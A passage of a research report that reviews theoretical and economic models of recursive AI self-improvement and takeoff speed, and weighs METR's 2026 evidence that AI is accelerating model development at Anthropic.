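A more abstract argument is that today's systems lack something that sustained self-improvement requires. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) start from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that a machine below some level of complexity can build only machines simpler than itself, while a machine above that level can build its equals or superiors. Von Neumann's self-copying machine gets past that level by carrying a blueprint of itself.

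The software version uses a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Write φ_e for what the program with source code e does, and let f be any computable procedure that turns one program into another. Then there is some program e for which

φ_e ≃ φ_f(e),

meaning that e and f(e) behave identically. Suppose f turns any source code x into a program that prints x. The theorem then guarantees a program that prints its own source code. Zhang and colleagues instead let f produce a program that simulates x for a limited number of steps, scores the run and outputs an edited x. The theorem now guarantees a program that tests and edits itself, and its output can do the same in turn.

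Zhang and colleagues prove that such a program can eventually reach any other program by editing itself, including its own method of editing. They also prove a converse, that any finite, self-contained program that can direct changes to every part of itself must contain a description of itself and a way to run that description. From this they conjecture that only systems with this structure can sustain recursive self-modification. Language models don't appear to have it. A model's weights are far too large to fit in the text it can read at once, it has no established way to inspect or control them, and agents that rewrite their scaffolding don't change the model itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why current self-improvement loops plateau.

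The theorem applies to self-contained systems, and a research loop is not self-contained. The weights, training code and data sit in files that an agent can copy, edit and run, so it can train a successor and measure it without simulating itself. Zhang and colleagues reply that any such outside description is approximate and could leave blind spots. That is a real risk, but human engineers have always worked with approximate descriptions, and they have produced better models without being able to predict what each weight does.

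Crossing the threshold would not guarantee improvement either. Zhang and colleagues state that improvement depends on how the program scores and edits itself, and they prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification makes the program better. A system with a complete blueprint of itself would still need good tests of its changes.

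## What does each reading imply for takeoff speed?

A research loop with good tests could still produce slow progress. If each improvement helps only a little in finding the next one, AI research would speed up for a while and then slow down, whether or not self-training works. Economists have modeled this feedback, and a self-training plateau could enter their models at several points. Its effect on takeoff speed would depend on where it enters.

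### Two feedback paths

Cunningham and colleagues begin with algorithmic efficiency, A. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, A doubles. By one measure, the time it takes to train a model to GPT-2's level, A rose about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026.

AI capabilities, C, depend on the quality of the algorithms, A, and on the computing power used for training. The simplest version of the model keeps computing power and the number of human researchers fixed, so any acceleration has to come from the algorithms. A affects the rate of further improvement directly, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. It also has an indirect effect, because better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements.

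The elasticities along a path multiply, and the results for separate paths add up, so

total elasticity = d + a × b.

Here d is the direct effect of A on the rate of improvement, a is the effect of A on capabilities, and b is the effect of capabilities on the rate of improvement. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a total above one, because if A doubles, the next year's gain must also double just to keep the percentage growth rate the same.

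The table uses invented numbers, with d at 0.4, a at 0.8 and a first doubling of A that takes 12 months.

| b | Total elasticity | Months for each doubling of A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2, 20.9 | Progress fizzles out |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | Progress accelerates |

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, d is well below one, and studies of AI software have also found it to be below one. Acceleration would therefore have to come from the path through AI capabilities.

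Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simpler example of the same threshold in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. In their example, AI researchers run on a fixed stock of hardware and each write one paper a month. Whenever their papers double the efficiency of AI software, the hardware can run twice as many researchers. The first doubling takes one researcher, who writes two papers.

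If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each needs 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

Eth and Davidson summarise this with r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Once AI does all the research, and the amount of research grows in proportion to software quality, r is above one exactly when the total elasticity is above one.

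A fizzle can still begin with a year of rapid change just after AI takes over AI research. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson very roughly compare to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, including the contribution of new hardware.

### Data and falling returns

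A self-training plateau enters the model most directly through data, which Cunningham and colleagues add as an input to capabilities in a fuller version. If human-written data run short and a model's own outputs stop helping, better algorithms have too little useful data to learn from, and *a* falls. In the accelerating case above, the path through capabilities supplies 0.8 of the total of 1.2. If *a* fell to zero, the total would drop to 0.4, and each doubling would take about 52% longer than the last.

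A shortage of human text is plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that after 2028 new internet data will probably arrive too slowly to sustain even the current pace of AI progress. They expect the shortage to matter less for AI research than for fields such as biology, because an AI agent can quickly test whether a change to a training program works, while biological experiments are slower, noisier and more expensive.

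In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are also unsure that a data shortage would stop progress. They accept that naive training on self-generated data leads to a plateau or to degeneration. But a model that uses extra computing power to search or reason can produce better outputs than it would by default, and the next model can train on those. If this works broadly, more computing power would yield more useful data, and the shortage would slow progress without stopping it.

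The difficulty is knowing which outputs are better, because a model's advantage as a judge of its own work tends to run out. Genewein and colleagues call the general version of this difficulty the "Evaluation Problem", and think recursive self-improvement might stall or degenerate if good feedback can't keep up with the systems it evaluates.

The damage would also depend on how much algorithmic progress comes from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one group that found most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, and the writer Beren Millidge, who argues that most of it consists of better data. If Millidge is right, a plateau in self-generated data would remove much of what the model includes in algorithmic progress. AI companies could partly compensate by spending their growing revenue on human-made data and experiments, but that feedback loop runs through the economy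 and is probably slower.

Returns can fall even when data are plentiful. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider

C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises C from 10 to 100, but raising A again to 100 leaves C at 100. The algorithms keep improving while the AI does not, until someone builds more hardware.

A mild version of this is plausible, because there is evidence that algorithmic progress so far has mostly helped large training runs. But that may also be because researchers had little reason to develop algorithms for small runs while computing power kept growing. An AI system working with fixed hardware might look for different algorithms. Either way, a plateau with this cause would not be evidence about self-training.

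### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI progress might also accelerate only in the skills that AI research needs. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. An AI could therefore keep improving at optimising training code without getting much better at running a hospital.

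Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how their response to better algorithms changes over time. Suppose the total elasticity through narrow capabilities is 1.2, but every 1% rise in A lowers the elasticity of broad capabilities to A by 0.3%, a response Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the total elasticity minus this decline exceeds one, and here it is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by 15%, while the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by 7%.

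The evidence on self-training best fits narrow acceleration. Training works best where a program can check the answers, and much of AI research consists of code whose speed and test results a program can measure. If models plateau on tasks without such checks, AI research could accelerate while progress on those tasks lags. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, and in September 2026 suggested that it might bring solutions to old mathematical puzzles while progress in messier fields remains slow.

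A takeoff that began in code and mathematics could broaden quickly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system optimizing for a benchmark score might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others, and this could produce a burst of progress that ends by itself. Suppose training requires two processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency A follows

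1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Now suppose AI can improve only the second process, and A₁ stays at 1.

| A₂ | Total computing cost | Overall efficiency, A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The first tenfold improvement raises overall efficiency by 82%, and the next one by only 9%. A can't exceed 1, however good the second process becomes. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to algorithms instead of research tasks. An observer who measured progress during the first improvement might conclude that self-sustaining acceleration had begun.

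A spurt can also end because a component is close to its best possible performance. If a piece of code runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, no researcher can more than double its speed.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. They point to a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found speedups cheaply at first, but their progress roughly plateaued after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labour cost around $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' progress looks like a spurt, although their curve comes from a single run on a small model.

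### Forethought's estimates

The models so far describe when progress accelerates, but not how much faster it would become or when it would stop. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates the period after AI can fully automate AI research. They define full automation as a company being able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The simulations hold hardware fixed and draw four numbers from the ranges below.

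| Parameter | Low | Middle | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Researchers' estimates, a simple economic model and judgement |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Image-recognition data, heavily adjusted |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning, with much guesswork |
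| Times the pace doubles when parallel research labour doubles, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumptions about duplicated work and the need for experiments |

Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. They stress that readers shouldn't trust the exact numbers.

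In the middle case, most of the rapid progress comes from the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so software progress at eight times the recent pace, with no new hardware, gives about four years of overall progress per year. That passes the three-year mark before any acceleration. The acceleration is slight because, with r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the one before, and r falls below one after software has gone only a sixth of the way to its limits.

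The middle value of r also depends on several judgements. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it to allow for gains in capability as well as efficiency, and raise it again to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run. Then they lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer develop algorithms for ever-larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. Leaving out any one of these three reductions would give noticeably faster acceleration.

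Chan and colleagues reach a more dramatic result from other estimates of r, whose central values range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at its average and nothing else got in the way, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the 90% intervals are wide, and in two of the three areas they include values well below one. The estimates also come from a period when computing power grew rapidly, and that growth may have produced some of the gains attributed to researchers.

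Even with r fixed, the speed of the acceleration depends on how well extra researchers can work in parallel. Chan and colleagues' average figures imply that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of discovery by 2.6, although some of them would probably duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden assume that duplication limits this factor to about 1.5. With that assumption and the same r, a tenfold speed-up would take around three years.

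None of this settles how much a self-training plateau would matter, because Davidson and Houlden do not distinguish progress through synthetic data from progress through new algorithms. They assume that better software will keep improving capabilities as it has in the past, but acknowledge that AI companies may have to spend substantial computing power generating good data, which they didn't need to do before. Their model could represent a plateau only as a lower r or nearer limits.

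Suppose a plateau halved r to 0.6 and left the other middle values unchanged. Each doubling of software would then take at least 15% longer than the last, so progress would slow instead of accelerating, and the eightfold speed-up would be gone in about a year and a half. Progress would still be very fast in the first year, and software would have doubled up to 15 times by the time the speed-up ended. At the recent pace of one doubling every three months, 15 doublings would take almost four years.

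### Why infinite growth needs ever-shorter cycles

If total elasticity stays above one, the equations have A reaching infinity in a finite time. In the first table's accelerating case, the doubling times (12 months, 10.4, 9.1 and so on) add up to about 93 months, so A would double infinitely many times in under eight years. Researchers don't expect this to happen, and treat it as a sign that the model must break down before then.

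In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that the mathematics changes once the model includes the time each cycle of self-improvement takes. An improvement can help with further research only after someone has built and deployed the better system. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time, and proves that capability goes to infinity in finite time only if two conditions hold.

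1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in capability add up to an unlimited total.

If the cycles take 12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into 24 months, so capability would reach infinity even if each cycle added only one point. If they take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on (12 divided by the cycle number), they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. Capability then stays finite at every date, however large the gain per cycle. The same is true if cycles have any minimum length.

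Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of improvement. An agent can change its scaffolding in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months to develop and use, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. Chan and colleagues estimate that current training runs at the leading companies take three months or more.

Companies could shorten training runs. For instance, if algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, Eth and Davidson suggest using a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful system. Davidson and Houlden added retraining time to their simulations in a similar way, and the results barely changed. But a training run cut to a third or a tenth of its length would still take much longer than one cut to nearly zero.

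Ord's result limits the shape of a takeoff more than its speed. Suppose each cycle takes three months and squares a system's capability score. A score of 10 would become 100, then 10,000, and after a year it would be a 1 followed by 16 zeros, which is still finite. Ord considers a more moderate sequence plausible, in which growth speeds up while AI shortens the cycles, settles into a faster exponential once they can't get much shorter, and levels off as systems approach some limit. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

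The result also weakens the simple test for an explosion, which is whether total elasticity exceeds one. A measured value above one is some evidence, but elasticities can change outside the measured range, so Ord recommends tracking generation times as well.

A fundamental limit on self-training could lengthen improvement cycles. A round of self-training needs no new pretraining run, so it can be much shorter than many other ways of improving a model. If self-training stopped producing gains, progress would depend more on new pretraining runs and large experiments. The limit would then reduce the number of improvements per year as well as the size of each one.

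### Running both readings through the model

If the fundamental-limit reading is correct, its effect on takeoff speed depends on how much of the feedback from AI capabilities to AI research passes through self-training. Genewein and colleagues distinguish improvements to an AI system's code and design from improvements it passes on through data, and the limit applies most directly to the second kind. Even Zenil and colleagues accept that running faster code against a trusted benchmark gives a real signal of improvement.

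In the accelerating example, the path through capabilities contributes 0.8 of the total of 1.2. If none of that 0.8 depends on self-training in closed loops, the limit makes no difference. If a quarter of it does, the total falls to 1.0 and growth becomes steady. If half does, the total falls to 0.8 and progress gradually dies out. A limit that also covered externally checked loops could remove more of the 0.8, but self-play in games and computer-checked proofs are strong evidence against a limit that broad.

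If the plateaus are fixable, the timing of the fixes matters as much as their size, as the growth-spurt formula can illustrate. Let A₁ be the part of training that a self-training plateau holds back, and suppose other research has already raised A₂ to 100. A fix that raises A₁ from 1 to 10 at once then lifts overall efficiency from 0.99 to 9.1. If A₂ were still 1, the same fix would lift it only from 0.50 to 0.91. A long plateau can therefore end in a sudden jump, because improvements elsewhere accumulate without showing much effect until the fix arrives.

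If the same tenfold gain in A₁ comes from ten successive improvements of 26% each, each one raises overall efficiency by about 25%. The fixes to self-training so far look more like these smaller improvements, since each one extended a particular loop and none removed plateaus everywhere.

Fixing self-training plateaus would matter little if something else limited progress more. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the leading training runs. Nobody knows whether it does. Small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones, but they may miss methods that work only at scale.

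Researchers define "takeoff" differently, which can affect how abrupt these outcomes look. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the speed at which capabilities improve, which is what the table covers, from the speed at which they change the economy. Capabilities could jump very quickly inside a company's laboratory without any visible effect on the economy. The paper also describes a gradual view, associated with the researcher Paul Christiano, in which each advance has visible effects before the next major one, and a bottleneck view, in which basic constraints limit the pace even if AI does the research.

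| Reading | Circumstances | Effect in the model | Implied takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental limit | Research loop relies heavily on self-training | Feedback through capabilities weakens, probably taking the total below one | Fast at first, then slowing |
| Fundamental limit | Research loop relies on experiments and other outside checks | Little change | Fast or slow, depending on r, computing power and generation time |
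| Fundamental limit | Applies only where answers are hard to check | Broad capabilities respond less and less to better algorithms | Fast in code and mathematics, slower elsewhere |
| Fixable method | Fixes arrive piecemeal | The weak part improves along with the rest | Steady, or gradually accelerating if the total exceeds one |
| Fixable method | One large fix arrives late | A bottleneck disappears after other parts have advanced | Sudden jump, then a pace set by the next bottleneck |
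| Fixable method | Computing power or training time is the tighter constraint | Overall efficiency barely changes | About the same as without the fix |

The two readings are therefore compatible with many of the same takeoff speeds. Takeoff could be fast even if self-training has a fundamental limit, and it could be slow even if every plateau is fixable.

Most of the numbers needed to choose between these rows are guesses. The evidence is best for returns to software research, but even there researchers had to use the number of people who published papers as a proxy for research effort. Estimates of the initial speed-up rely largely on the opinions of a few researchers, and estimates of how far software is from its limits rely largely on rough comparisons with the human brain. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable,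 although their rough calibration suggests that the feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Ord does not estimate the shortest possible generation time. None of these models includes an estimate of how much AI progress depends on self-training, which matters most for whether plateaus in self-training would slow a takeoff.

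## Is AI progress speeding up or levelling off in 2026?

Researchers can measure how fast AI is improving overall, although economists' takeoff models don't estimate how much AI progress depends on self-training. If plateaus in self-training were already holding back the leading companies, their models should be improving more slowly than before. Models are improving faster at Anthropic, which gave outside evaluators unusually detailed access in 2026.

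### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evaluators, from METR, published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

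METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At this rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

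Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Recent internal models continue the faster trend, which makes it harder to explain the results as a single jump, perhaps from one unusually large training run. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the usual rate.

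*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. METR's tentative guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

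### How firm is the doubling?

The figure of 1.9 depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations from METR for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

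The finding also covers only well-specified tasks. The news agency AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR measured. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics focused mainly on programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Good scores can mislead even in programming. In a March study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

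Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR published its analysis of the index, but the redactions removed its analysis of bottlenecks and its reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. The 80% figure is therefore much harder for outsiders to assess than the 1.9.

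Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

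Industry-wide totals can grow at an increasing rate even if each company's growth rate stays the same. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it.

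### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI has become much better at research, discoveries should be coming faster. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change around January 2026 in public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithm optimisation.

The clearest change was in security. OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, had 6 disclosed vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 up to 5 August. AI demonstrably found at least 18 of those 39. Firefox's count rose from 210 to 342 over nearly the same period. The number of known attacks that exploit vulnerabilities grew much less, perhaps because many of the new vulnerabilities are minor or because attackers take months to use them.

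Mathematics probably accelerated too, but METR found this hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 new combinatorics papers in July, up from 377 in January, which could mean more discoveries or just more papers. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026. For example, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomial functions. METR considers these solutions only weak evidence of acceleration.

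Optimisation showed no clear acceleration, even though it is the closest of the three areas to AI research. METR tracked seven measures, including the speed of training small models, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the theoretical cost of multiplying large matrices. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. AI systems made five contributions to the public contest to train NanoGPT faster, but these account for a fairly small share of the total progress.

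METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", since AI systems have set several records in optimisation. People may have spent more money on finding vulnerabilities, or current models may be better suited to that work. Another likely reason is that AI companies have little incentive to publish the better training methods they find.

Some gains are also smaller than they sound. AlphaEvolve sped up one piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, but this cut total training time by only 1%. The public record therefore doesn't contradict METR's later findings at Anthropic, but it provides no independent evidence that algorithmic discovery has sped up.

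### Is the feedback strong enough?

Faster progress doesn't have to be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues rearranged their condition for self-sustaining acceleration so that they could estimate it from data. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithms > 1.

The strength of the loop can be defined as the return to research multiplied by the response of capabilities to algorithms. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The response of capabilities to algorithms is about 6.5, measured in points on the Epoch index, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

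The remaining response must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher must make AI research more than about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if upgrading from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

To estimate the real response, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is

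ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9% per point. The loop's strength is then 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by 48%, when it would have to raise it by 100%.

The 9% may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also calls a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely, meaning AI help worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster engineers don't provide.

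The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last 4 points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. This example is hypothetical, and nobody has published the measurements that would show whether something similar has happened.

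A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Call its strength L, and suppose that hiring and new hardware produce 1% of improvement. The better AI adds a further L%, that improvement adds L²%, and so on. In the long run, growth is

1/(1 − L)

times what it would be without the loop. If L is 0.5, the pace doubles and then stays there for as long as companies keep adding researchers and hardware at the usual rate. The doubling at Anthropic could therefore come from a loop half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. It could also be an early stage of a loop with a strength above one, and a single year of scores is too short to tell them apart.

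### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra gives the most dramatic interpretation of METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

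1. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms, which Anthropic calls compute multipliers. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. A pace of 2 to 3 times then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
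3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra suggests, it may be around tenfold.

Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that each researcher in effect has ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, close to her estimate. She argues that the process could compound very quickly if better models then speed up researchers even more, and a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

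The second step squares any error in the first. The table applies Cotra's method, without the third step, to METR's range of estimates, assuming that algorithms and training compute each supplied half of the earlier progress.

| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

The figure for all developers, 1.4, would imply a threefold speed-up, and METR's range would imply anything from almost no speed-up to one of more than twentyfold. The square comes from assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how well the two can replace each other, and they describe it as inconclusive.

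Earlier estimates of the speed-up were lower. In METR (2026), a survey of technical workers, the median respondent said AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question. Kwa (2026) inferred a speed-up of more than twofold at Anthropic from the eightfold rise in merged code, assuming each line was as good as before, though others at METR disagree. Both estimates predate the models behind the twelvefold reports, and the survey was not limited to Anthropic, so they don't refute Cotra's number.

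On the assumptions in the table, Cotra's calculation also suggests that doubling the pace of progress takes 9 times the original labour, and doubling it again takes 49 times the original. If Cotra's estimate is right, AI has already made Anthropic's researchers many times faster but has only doubled the company's rate of progress. For progress to compound as she describes, the speedup from each new model would have to exceed these rising labour requirements.

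### Why Naam finds a larger gap

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is sceptical of an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argued in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology, but thinks that progress keeps getting harder and that companies may need better AI just to maintain the current pace.

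Naam uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but the 9% and 15% figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.8 times stronger. The threshold is the same, so the difference must come mainly from the estimate of how much improvements in AI raise research effort. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate this, which multiplies the share of the research budget spent on running AI models by an exponent of about 0.15 to 0.3. The exponent reflects the extent to which better models can substitute for more copies of a model.

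They have almost no data on that share. The table assumes 10% and compares the results with those from reported productivity gains.

| Basis for the estimate | Rise in research effort per index point | Strength of the loop | Times stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain over 16 points | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Twofold gain over 16 points | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1.4-fold gain over 16 points | 2.1% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
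| 10% of spending, exponent 0.3 | 3.0% | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 10% of spending, exponent 0.15 | 1.5% | 0.10 | 10.3 |

The spending method gives almost exactly Naam's range, so his figure may come from that method. Replacing the fourfold gain with the lower figures from METR's survey would also bring the gap close to his.

The spending method has its own problems, because it assumes that companies divide their budgets in the most productive way and its exponent relies on research from 2023. The share of research budgets spent on running AI models is also changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI models took half of the research budget, the same calculation would put the strength of the loop between 0.49 and 0.98. But research effort would also have grown faster than the model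 assumes, so the return to research would be lower unless algorithmic progress had kept up.

METR's assessment appeared after Naam's essay and weakens one of the essay's arguments, that there were no signs of acceleration. The assessment is also hard to reconcile with a loop strength of only 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise long-run growth by 11% to 25%. METR's estimates imply that AI raised Anthropic's pace by about 60%, from 1.2 to 1.9 times the old rate, which would take a loop strength of about 0.4.

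That comparison depends on METR's 80% figure, which has little public evidence behind it, and on growth having settled down. A sudden rise in the use of AI agents could speed up research for a year or two even if the loop is weak, and the pace would then fall back. So the evidence favours a stronger loop than Naam's, but it doesn't show that the loop has reached the threshold.

### The forecasting record

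Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be next. METR's findings surprised many specialists. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

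Longer-range forecasts may also have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) whether growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Anthropic's pace has since roughly doubled in a single year, but that is only one company, and the increase is short of a tripling.

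Some forecasts now put full automation much earlier. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa used a simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, to predict 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. In November, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz places METR's result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress.

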